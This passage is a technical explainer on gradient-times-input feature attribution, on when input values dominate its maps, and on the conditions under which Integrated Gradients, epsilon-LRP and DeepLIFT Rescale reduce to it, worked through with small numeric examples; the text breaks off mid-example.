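# When gradient-times-input attribution shows the input instead of the model

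## What gradient-times-input computes, and what it means for the input to dominate

Gradient-times-input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores each feature of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, by multiplying the feature's value by the output's sensitivity to that feature. Researchers and engineers use these scores to learn what a trained network relies on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation. A known weakness of the method is that, for many inputs, the feature values determine the pattern of the scores almost alone, so the scores look much the same whatever the network has learned. Several more elaborate methods also multiply by the input and can share this weakness.

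A classifier is a network that assigns inputs to classes. It takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which for a grey image has one number per pixel, and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution usually concerns the logit of one chosen class, here S(x), and leaves out the softmax because of saturation. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates saturation with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, applied to the sum of two inputs. If the first input is 100 and the second is 0, the first contributes 0.5 to the sigmoid's output. If the second is also raised to 100, each contributes only 0.25, because the output was already at its ceiling and the two inputs now share the same rise. Before the sigmoid, the first input contributes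 100 in both cases.

The gradient of S at x is the vector of partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, one per feature. Each is the rate at which the logit changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly, and one backward pass computes them all. An attribution map also has one score per feature, but that score is meant to express how much the feature contributed to the chosen output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap in the shape of the input, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it.

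To credit a feature with part of the output, we have to compare the feature's presence with its absence. A baseline is the reference input that represents this absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. For text, they suggest a vector of zeros in place of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model.

### The product and its origin

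Gradient-times-input gives feature i the score

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Near x, the logit behaves roughly like a straight line in xᵢ with slope ∂S/∂xᵢ. If someone set xᵢ to zero, the logit should therefore fall by about xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and taking the same step for all features at once gives

S(x) − S(0) ≈ x₁ · ∂S/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂S/∂xₙ

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, interpret the scores as dividing up the difference between the prediction and the prediction for an all-zero input. The method therefore has a baseline, although the user never picks one.

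In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact. Each score is a coefficient times a value, which practitioners regularly inspect when they debug such models. In a network the slope can change, so the estimate can be poor. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its incoming sum if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. With a bias of −10, it computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 11 the output and the slope are both 1, so the product is 11, but removing x would lower the output by only 1. The product can also be too small. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the product is 0, although removing x would lower the output from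 1 to 0.

The gradient was originally multiplied by the input for a practical reason, to improve saliency maps. Earlier maps showed the gradient alone and tend to be noisy on photographs, a problem that *SmoothGrad* (2017) tackles by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into 200 classes and found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps substantially. Their evidence was a visual comparison of example photographs and their maps, with negative scores masked out. This was a side result, as the work mainly proposed another method, DeepLIFT. In a second experiment, they used simulated DNA sequences that counted as positive only if two short patterns occurred together. DeepLIFT found both patterns, but gradient-times-input missed one.

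Multiplying the gradient by the input often sharpens the maps, but, as Ancona and colleagues later noted, it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image. A crisp photograph multiplied by almost any pattern of noise still shows much of its outline.

The method is still in everyday use. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lists it as Input X Gradient in its *Algorithm Descriptions*. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) applies it to the word embeddings of language models, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers studying the internals of networks rediscovered it under the name attribution patching.

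### Three other methods with an input factor

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, lets the user choose a baseline x′ and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Programs approximate this average by computing the gradient at about 20 to 300 points along the line.

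Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the value of the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In its epsilon form, epsilon-LRP, unit i receives the relevance

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ + bⱼ ± ε)

from the units j that it feeds. Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j, bⱼ is the bias of unit j, and ε is a small number, with the same sign as the rest of the denominator, that prevents division by something close to zero. Each unit thus passes its relevance back in proportion to the weighted activations that it received. The input factor is harder to spot in this formula, but at the first layer xᵢ stands in every term of the sum.

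DeepLIFT, with its Rescale rule, gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ

where mᵢ comes from the ordinary chain rule with one substitution. At a nonlinearity f whose incoming sum is z for the input and z′ for the baseline, the ratio (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′) takes the place of the derivative f′(z). The rule replaces the slope at a point by the average slope over the whole step from the baseline.

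For the ReLU with a bias of −10, at x = 11 and with a baseline of zero, IG and DeepLIFT Rescale both give the correct score of 1. The slope is 0 along the first 10/11 of the path and 1 along the rest, so the average slope is 1/11, and multiplying it by 11 gives 1. Both methods correct the gradient-like term but still multiply it by the input. Ancona and colleagues worked out conditions under which some of these methods exactly equal gradient-times-input.

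### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues give a better reason to multiply by the input than sharper pictures. Their reason rests on the distinction between local and global attribution. Local attribution describes how the output responds to a very small change around the given input. Global attribution describes how much a feature, at its actual value, contributed to the output relative to a baseline.

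The paper's example is a linear model that predicts the total capital C after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 dollars in the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an investor with one more dollar should put it into the second investment, where it brings almost ten times as much. Multiplying the gradient by the inputs gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital came from the first investment. (The paper misprints the second product as 1,000, but its stated total of 115,000 confirms the larger figure.) The gradient and the product rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

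Ancona and colleagues think people who want an explanation usually want global attribution. Local attribution suits other tasks, such as finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier fail. Captum lets users choose between the two with the `multiply_by_inputs` option in its IG code. The option is on by default, and turning it off returns only the average gradient.

Many writers use the words "local" and "global" differently. Higgs and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour, and in that sense every map discussed so far is local. They use the terms "sensitivity" and "attribution" for the distinction that the investments illustrate.

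They also give an example in which sensitivity and gradient-times-input produce very different scores. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations in x, y and z whose solution circles around one of two lobes and switches between them chaotically. The network's gradient is largest near the centre, between the lobes, because a small change in x or y there can decide which lobe comes next. But x and y are close to zero at the centre, so their products with the gradient are small. Over 500 sampled states, the signed correlation between the sensitivity scores and the scores from gradient-times-input and LRP lay between −0.08 and 0.02, so the sensitivity scores were not even a rough guide to the others.

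### When the input dominates

Input domination means that the pattern of a product map comes mainly from the input factor rather than the model. The two investments come close to this. If we swap their returns, the model becomes C = 10 · x₁ + 1.05 · x₂, the products become 1,000,000 and 1,050, and the first investment still ranks first. Because it holds a hundred times as much money, it ranks first under every model whose second coefficient is less than a hundred times its first. The ranking therefore shows how the investor split the money but almost nothing about the returns.

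Both maps are correct. The first investment contributed more under both models, and a map of contributions should show that. The mistake is to infer from "x₁ has the largest score" that "this model puts the greatest weight on x₁", which is false of the original model and true of the swapped one. A map that follows the input is misleading if someone reads it as evidence about the model when a different model would have produced a map that looks the same.

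Whether two maps look the same depends on what the reader takes from them. The swap did change the numbers, raising the first investment's share of the capital from about 91 to 99.9 per cent. A negative coefficient would have made its score negative, which would show in a signed map but not in an absolute map, which keeps only the size of each score. Anyone who has the exact scores and the input can recover the gradient by dividing the scores by the input, except at features whose value is zero. Those features score zero under any model, and they make up most of the image in a picture of a white digit on a black background. People who look at a heatmap judge whether the pattern makes sense, without doing this division.

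*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) states the criterion in general terms. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that do not affect its output. Whether an invariance matters depends on the task. An engineer who is debugging a network can reject a method whose maps stay the same when the network's weights change. Similarly, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained anything about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

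For comparison, they use an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in an image without using a model or training data. Its output on photographs looks much like some saliency maps and can highlight regions that seem relevant to the class. By their similarity measure, the closest match was guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, rather than gradient-times-input. But *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) also lists a tendency to behave like an edge detector among the known problems of gradient-times-input.

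Two models can produce similar maps even when the input does not dominate. Two good bird classifiers, for example, may rely on the same markings, and then their maps should agree. A fair test needs a second model that certainly differs from the first, so Adebayo and colleagues used networks with random weights. The structure of the input was still visible in those networks' gradient-times-input maps.

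## When the other methods equal gradient-times-input exactly

On many networks, Integrated Gradients (IG), epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT Rescale give exactly the same scores as gradient-times-input, so the input dominates their maps just as much. The conditions for this differ by method, and later summaries often confuse them, mostly over biases. Epsilon-LRP equals gradient-times-input with or without biases, but the usual proofs for IG and DeepLIFT Rescale require a network without them.

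A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show the differences. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − b) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first hidden unit has a bias of −b and the second has none. We start with b = 0 and the input (2, 1). The two units receive the sums 4 and 1, so f = 3 · 4 − 1 = 11. Both units are active, so we get the gradient for each input by multiplying the weights along each path to the output and adding the products. For x₁ this gives 3 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 2, and for x₂ it gives 3 · 2 − 1 · (−1) = 7. Multiplying by the inputs gives the scores (4, 7), which sum to 11.

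With b = 2, the first unit receives 2 instead of 4, and f falls to 3 · 2 − 1 = 5. Both units remain active, so the gradient is still (2, 7) and the product is still (4, 7). These scores sum to 11, but the output is now 5. The output for an all-zero input is 0 in both cases, so a method that satisfies completeness must return scores that sum to 5.

### Epsilon-LRP, with or without biases

In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP reduces to gradient-times-input by following the relevance back through two layers. Let zⱼ be the incoming sum of unit j, including its bias, and let xⱼ be the unit's output after the ReLU. As ε tends to 0, unit i receives the relevance

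rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ

An active ReLU passes its incoming sum on unchanged, so zⱼ = xⱼ, and we can write xⱼ in the denominator. An inactive ReLU outputs 0. Its share of the relevance from the layer above is proportional to its output, so it receives nothing and drops out of the sum. An active unit j got its own relevance from the units k above it by the same rule:

rⱼ = Σₖ rₖ · wₖⱼxⱼ / xₖ

Putting this into the formula for rᵢ gives

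rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / xⱼ) · (wₖⱼxⱼ / xₖ) · rₖ = xᵢ · Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼᵢ · wₖⱼ · rₖ / xₖ

The activation xⱼ of the middle layer has cancelled. In a deeper network the activations of every hidden layer cancel in the same way, and only xᵢ at the bottom and the denominator at the very top remain. That last denominator is the logit S. If the relevance also starts at S, the two cancel as well. What remains is xᵢ times the sum, over all routes through active units, of the product of the weights along the route. The chain rule multiplies and adds the same weights, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The sum is therefore ∂S/∂xᵢ, and

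rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the example with b = 0, the relevance starts at 11. The hidden units contribute 3 · 4 = 12 and −1 to the output, so they receive 11 · 12/11 = 12 and 11 · (−1)/11 = −1. The first unit's sum of 4 came from 2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so each input receives 6. The second unit's sum of 1 came from 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and 1. The totals are 6 − 2 = 4 for x₁ and 6 + 1 = 7 for x₂.

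The proof requires the relevance to start at the logit S, but starting it at the class probability p only multiplies every score by p/S and leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. This is consistent with Shrikumar and colleagues (2017), who call the two methods equivalent within a scaling factor. The size of ε can matter more. At an active unit with incoming sum z, a positive ε multiplies the relevance by z/(z + ε). This factor is about 0.99 for z = 1 and ε = 0.01, but a large ε changes the pattern because it weakens routes through barely active units much more than other routes.

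Ancona and colleagues proved the same result in a form that also covers other nonlinearities. They keep the chain rule but replace the slope f′(z) at each nonlinearity by some other function g(z). The modified derivative is a sum over all paths from feature i to the output:

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights · product of the g(z))

Their Proposition 1 states that epsilon-LRP gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ with g(z) = f(z)/z, the ratio of a nonlinearity's output to its input. The proof is by induction from the output down. Suppose the formula holds in one layer, so that rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂ᵍS/∂xⱼ. The rule of epsilon-LRP then gives, one layer further down,

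rᵢ = Σⱼ ∂ᵍS/∂xⱼ · (xⱼ / zⱼ) · wⱼᵢ · xᵢ

Since xⱼ = f(zⱼ), the ratio in brackets is g(zⱼ), and the sum over j is one more step of the modified chain rule. The right-hand side is therefore xᵢ · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ. To compute epsilon-LRP, programmers can have a library such as TensorFlow return f(z)/z in place of each nonlinearity's derivative, run ordinary backpropagation, and multiply the result by the input.

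For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 above zero and 0 below it, the same as the slope. The modified derivative therefore equals the ordinary one, which is the first half of Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3. For other activations, f(z)/z equals the slope f′(z) everywhere only if f is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, meets this condition. The 2016 proof requires only that activations be piecewise linear, which is slightly too weak. A unit that outputs its input up to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 and its ratio is 1/2.

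### Where the bias goes

Both proofs hold with nonzero biases as long as the denominator includes them, so that it equals the unit's actual incoming sum. With b = 2, the relevance starts at 5 and the hidden units receive 6 and −1. The first unit's sum of 2 now consists of 2 from x₁, 2 from x₂ and −2 from the bias, so its relevance of 6 splits into 6, 6 and −6. The second unit's relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the inputs again get 4 and 7. The bias gets −6, and the total matches the starting relevance, since 4 + 7 − 6 = 5.

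Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) give a third proof, in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, that accounts for the biases explicitly. They treat each bias as the weight of an extra input neuron whose value is always 1. The bias then receives a score like any other input, and the scores always add up to the output. Their proof also covers max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations, because the relevance and the gradient both go back only to that activation. But a heatmap shows the pixels and not the extra neurons, so a reader of the map (4, 7) would not see that the network had subtracted 6.

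A small change in the input can give the bias a large score. In the earlier example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a single ReLU with a bias of −10, the input and the bias both score 0 when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, the input scores slightly more than 10 and the bias scores −10.

Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, and then the equality fails. In the example with b = 2, the first unit would divide its relevance of 6 between the two inputs alone, 3 each, and the scores would be 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 + 1 = 4. The choice also affects a well-known objection to LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of the networks

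ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

which agree on every input. They report that LRP gives the two networks different scores at (3, 1). Without the bias in the denominator this is true, as the scores are (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). If the denominator includes the bias, both networks get (3, −1), as they must, because the gradient depends only on the function that a network computes. The objection therefore does not apply to the form of epsilon-LRP that equals gradient-times-input.

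Summaries of these results often require that the network have no biases. Adebayo and colleagues, citing Ancona and colleagues, write that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT Rescale both equal gradient-times-input on ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no biases. This is true, but epsilon-LRP can equal gradient-times-input even with biases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the reduction of epsilon-LRP fails when biases are present, though they credit the result to Ancona and colleagues, whose proof allows biases. Their statement is correct for the LRP rule in their survey, which omits the bias from the denominator. This matters in practice because most trained networks have biases. On an ordinary ReLU network, epsilon-LRP with a tiny ε and the bias in the denominator produces the same map as gradient-times-input.

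Kindermans and colleagues also observed the effect of the input factor on LRP maps. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are light strokes on a black background. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.8. Without noise, the LRP map was very crisp, partly, they note, because the map is a product with the input and the background pixels are zero. The map deteriorated as the noise increased, but the plain gradient stayed fairly stable, which suggested to them that the network was still using the same pixels.

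The plain gradient also marked the gaps at the top and bottom of a handwritten 4, where an extra stroke would make the digit a 9 or an 8. LRP gave almost no relevance to anything outside the strokes. Kindermans and colleagues judged the maps by eye and call the evaluation preliminary. However, the equality explains the result, because zero-valued pixels always score zero.

### DeepLIFT Rescale, without biases

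DeepLIFT Rescale fits into the same modified chain rule, with the Rescale ratio as g(z). Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ with g(z) = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

where z′ is again the unit's incoming sum for the baseline.

If the baseline is zero and the network has no biases, every unit in the first hidden layer receives z′ = 0. If also f(0) = 0, as for a ReLU, these units output 0, so the next layer receives only zeros, and so on through the network. Every reference value is then zero, and g(z) becomes f(z)/z, the ratio used in epsilon-LRP. DeepLIFT therefore equals epsilon-LRP under these conditions, which is the second half of Proposition 3.

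It does not yet say that DeepLIFT equals gradient-times-input. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, also passes through the origin, so DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP agree on a bias-free network of tanh units. Take a single tanh unit with weight 1 and input 2. Both methods give it a score of tanh(2), about 0.96. The slope there is only about 0.07, because the curve has almost levelled off, and gradient-times-input gives 0.14. To get from epsilon-LRP to the product, the units also have to be ReLUs or something similar. (With sigmoid units, f(0) is not zero, and even the step from DeepLIFT to epsilon-LRP fails.)

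*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) attributes to Ancona and colleagues the statement that the Rescale rule coincides with gradient-times-input whenever the baseline is zero and the activation function passes through the origin. This statement omits the necessary conditions on the biases and the shape of the units. The tanh unit is a counterexample without biases, and the example with b = 2 is a counterexample with only ReLU units.

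In that example, the first unit has an incoming sum of −2 and an output of 0 at the baseline, and a sum of 2 and an output of 2 at the input. Its ratio is therefore (2 − 0) / (2 − (−2)) = 1/2, whereas its slope is 1. The second unit has no bias, so its ratio is 1. The modified derivatives are 3 · ½ · 1 − 1 = 0.5 for x₁ and 3 · ½ · 2 + 1 = 4 for x₂. Multiplied by the input, they give (1, 4), which sums to 5 as completeness requires. With b = 0 both ratios are 1, and DeepLIFT returns (4, 7) like the other methods. Epsilon-LRP assigns −6 to the bias, but DeepLIFT never gives a bias a score, so it subtracts 3 from each of the scores of x₁ and x₂ instead.

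### Integrated Gradients on positively homogeneous networks

Because IG averages the gradient between the baseline and the input, it equals gradient-times-input if the baseline is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere on the line between them. Both hold for a positively homogeneous network with a zero baseline. This is a network whose output scales with its input:

S(ax) = a · S(x) for every a > 0

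A ReLU network without biases has this property. If we double the input, the incoming sums in the first hidden layer double, so the ReLU outputs double, and so on up to the logit. Max-pooling and average pooling also preserve the factor. In the example with b = 0, the output at (4, 2) is 3 · 8 − 2 = 22, twice the output at (2, 1). With b = 2, the output at (4, 2) is 3 · 6 − 2 = 16, more than twice the output at (2, 1), which is 5.

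To see what this means for the gradient, differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to xᵢ. The chain rule puts a factor a on the left, and the right-hand side has one already:

a · ∂S/∂xᵢ(ax) = a · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x)

Dividing by a shows that the gradient at ax equals the gradient at x. It is constant along the whole ray from zero through x, so its average between zero and x is its value at x, and

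IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

This result comes from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3 does not mention IG, and they proved that IG equals the product only for models that are linear or behave linearly on their task. Hesse and colleagues also treat functions that are homogeneous of degree k, for which S(ax) = aᵏ · S(x). The gradient then grows like aᵏ⁻¹ along the ray, so its average is 1/k of its final value. IG is therefore 1/k times the product, and the two maps have the same pattern.

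On a positively homogeneous network, S(0) = 0, so the completeness of IG means that the gradient-times-input scores also sum to S(x). Sarpong and Commey write in their survey that gradient-times-input is complete only for linear models, but that condition is too strict. The example with b = 0 is not linear, since f(2, 1) + f(1, 2) = 11 + 15 = 26 while f(3, 3) = 27, but its scores at (2, 1) still add up to the output.

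Hesse and colleagues tested the equality on networks of realistic size. They removed all biases from three standard image classifiers and trained them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They compared the product with a numerical approximation of IG. The mean relative difference was 1.2 per cent for AlexNet, 0.4 per cent for VGG16 and 0.0 per cent for ResNet-50, and they attribute the differences to the numerical approximation. Removing the biases lowered accuracy only slightly. The share of test images whose correct category was among the five ranked highest fell from 79.2 to 78.5 per cent for AlexNet, from 90.4 to 90.3 for VGG16 and from 92.6 to 91.1 for ResNet-50. Bias-free networks of this kind are therefore usable in practice, although most networks in use have biases.

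The equality is useful to Hesse and colleagues, who wanted to use attribution maps during training, for instance to penalise a network for relying on certain features. IG takes a lot of computation for this purpose because it needs many gradients per image, but on a bias-free network one gradient gives the same result. They argue that gradient-times-input on such networks has all the theoretical properties of IG, including completeness. They call it X-Gradient in this setting, although the formula is the same.

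None of these properties prevents input domination. The investment model C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂ is positively homogeneous and its scores are complete, but they still mostly reflect how the investor split the money. On a bias-free network, averaging the gradient over the path changes nothing, so IG has the same faults as gradient-times-input. Hesse and colleagues list the zero baseline as a limitation because it tends to give low scores to features close to zero, which can be misleading.

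With b = 2, the example is no longer homogeneous, and IG differs from gradient-times-input. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first unit's incoming sum is 4α − 2, where α runs from 0 to 1. The unit is inactive for the first half of the line and active for the second, so its average slope is 1/2. The second unit is active throughout. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, 4), and multiplying it by the input gives IG scores of (1, 4), the same as DeepLIFT's.

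The two methods agree here because the network has only one hidden layer. The incoming sum of a first-layer unit changes at a steady rate from z′ to z along the line, so the unit's average slope is exactly the ratio that the Rescale rule uses. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) includes a theorem that DeepLIFT Rescale amounts to applying IG one layer at a time. With several hidden layers and biases, the sums in the later layers may not change steadily, so the methods can differ.

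### Integrated Gradients from a single gradient

IG can also equal gradient-times-input on any network, whatever its units and biases, if someone computes it too coarsely. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the average gradient with m gradients, taken at the fractions 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1 of the way from the baseline to the input. With m = 1, the only gradient is the one at the input itself, so if the baseline is zero, the result is xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

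In the example with b = 2, one step therefore gives (4, 7). Three steps give (2, 5), because the first unit is active at two of the three points, and 101 steps give about (1.03, 4.03). Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and to take more steps if they do not. The one-step scores would fail this check because they sum to 11 instead of 5. On a positively homogeneous network, the scores pass after one step because they are already exact.

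### Linear models and any shared baseline

In a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, the gradient is w everywhere, and the baseline no longer has to be zero. IG averages a constant, and DeepLIFT has no nonlinearities to rescale, so both give feature i the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ

Gradient-times-input matches IG and DeepLIFT if we multiply the gradient by the difference from the baseline instead of by the raw input. In their usual form, gradient-times-input and epsilon-LRP always use a baseline of zero, so all four methods agree only when x′ = 0. If the two investments of 100,000 and 1,000 dollars each have a baseline of 1,000 dollars, IG and DeepLIFT give 99,000 · 1.05 = 103,950 to the first and 0 to the second, while the usual gradient-times-input still gives 105,000 and 10,000.

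Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 adds occlusion to the list. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records how much the output falls, which in a linear model is wᵢxᵢ. They also show that only linear models make these scores fully additive, meaning that the scores of any group of features sum to the change in output from setting the whole group to zero. In every other model, setting some group of features to zero together has a different effect from the sum of setting each to zero separately, and one number per feature cannot express both.

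This argument works whenever no ReLU switches on or off on the line from the baseline to the input, because the network is then linear along that line. In the example with b = −2, the first unit's bias is +2, so the unit is also active for the all-zero input. The output is 17 at (2, 1) and 6 at (0, 0), and IG and DeepLIFT both return (4, 7), which sums to the difference of 11. Having no biases is therefore sufficient for IG and DeepLIFT to equal the product, but not necessary. In this example, a bias makes them differ from the product only when it causes a unit to switch along the line.

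Networks can come close to this in practice. Ancona and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and found that all the methods they compared behaved alike. They concluded that the network was nearly linear, with each word contributing to the output independently of the others.

Adebayo and colleagues use the linear case to explain why IG maps keep the structure of the image, but their derivation mistakenly ends with the score (x − x′) · w/2 instead of (x − x′) · w. IG averages the model's gradient along the line from x′ to x, and for a linear model that gradient is w at every point. The factor of one half appears if one instead differentiates S(x′ + α(x − x′)) with respect to x. This puts a stray α under the integral, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2.

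The correct score is (x − x′) · w, which satisfies completeness. With a zero baseline, the correct scores of the two investments sum to the full capital of 115,000 dollars, while the halved scores would sum to only 57,500. A factor of one half would be right for a function homogeneous of degree 2, such as x₁ · x₂. The error does not affect the argument Adebayo and colleagues base on the formula, because halving every score leaves the pattern of the map unchanged. For a linear model with random weights, IG still returns a noisy version of the input image.

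The table lists the conditions for each method. "ReLU units" includes leaky ReLUs and other units that are linear on each side of zero.

| Method | Conditions | Resulting score of feature i |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-LRP | ReLU units; ε tends to 0; bias counted in the denominator; relevance starts at the logit; biases allowed | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | ReLU units; zero baseline; no biases | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
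| IG | Zero baseline; positively homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network without biases | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| IG | Zero baseline; network homogeneous of degree k | (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| IG from one gradient at the input | Zero baseline; any network | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ |
| IG, DeepLIFT Rescale, and the gradient times (x − x′) | Linear model; any shared baseline x′ | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ |

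## How far the methods part when the conditions fail

Most networks break at least one of the conditions in the table. They have biases, and many use curved activation functions. Language models also contain attention and normalisation layers, which multiply or divide one signal by another. In such networks, IG, DeepLIFT Rescale and epsilon-LRP no longer exactly equal gradient-times-input. How much the scores differ depends on the network. On a shallow text classifier they are almost the same, but in a language model, changing the gradient-like term can turn useless scores into good ones.

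### Removing features in groups

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods by a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when we set those features to zero. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness with a zero baseline, which IG satisfies. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

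By Proposition 4, the methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Take S = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires the scores (1, 1), which sum to 2. Setting both to zero also lowers it by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that sum to 1. The proposition is slightly too strong for IG and occlusion. The model x₁² + x₂ is not linear, but both methods give it the scores (x₁², x₂), which add up correctly for every group of features. For these two methods, the obstacle is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

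Trained networks usually have interactions between features, so Ancona and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predict the fall in output when features are removed. For each input, they drew 100 random groups of n features and correlated the groups' total scores with the falls in output. They repeated this for n from one to about 80 per cent of the features and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset. For MNIST they used a fully connected and a convolutional network, with four activation functions. They also tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and Inception V3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. For film reviews from IMDB they used the nearly linear network with one hidden layer and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the words in order.

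On the nearly linear network, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n with every method used. This result does not rule out input domination, because the model of the two investments would also pass the test perfectly.

IG and DeepLIFT also stayed close to each other on the image networks, even though they were no longer exactly equal. Occlusion was best for small groups but got steadily worse as the groups grew. On the fully connected MNIST network with tanh units, gradient-times-input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and their heatmaps looked speckled.

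One of their examples also shows that an empty background can get nonzero scores. They had scaled the MNIST pixels so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. For a handwritten 0 and a network of sigmoid units, IG gave high scores to the blank space inside the digit, and occlusion did not. They then set pixels to grey in order of score, highest first. Occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's ranking had the larger effect. A single blank pixel probably matters little here, while many together help to distinguish a 0 from other digits.

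### Two cases where a method breaks down

Epsilon-LRP failed on networks with sigmoid units or softplus units, which use ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. Epsilon-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the activation function's slope. For tanh, the ratio approaches the slope as z approaches zero. But a sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50 while the slope is only 0.25. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, which has the wrong sign. A unit whose incoming sum is near zero can therefore outweigh all the others. Ancona and colleagues suspect that this is why the scores were concentrated on a few pixels.

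DeepLIFT parted from IG on the LSTM, which uses gates that multiply one signal by another. The Rescale rule corrects the slope of a nonlinearity with one input but has no correction for a product. Ancona and colleagues give the example

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

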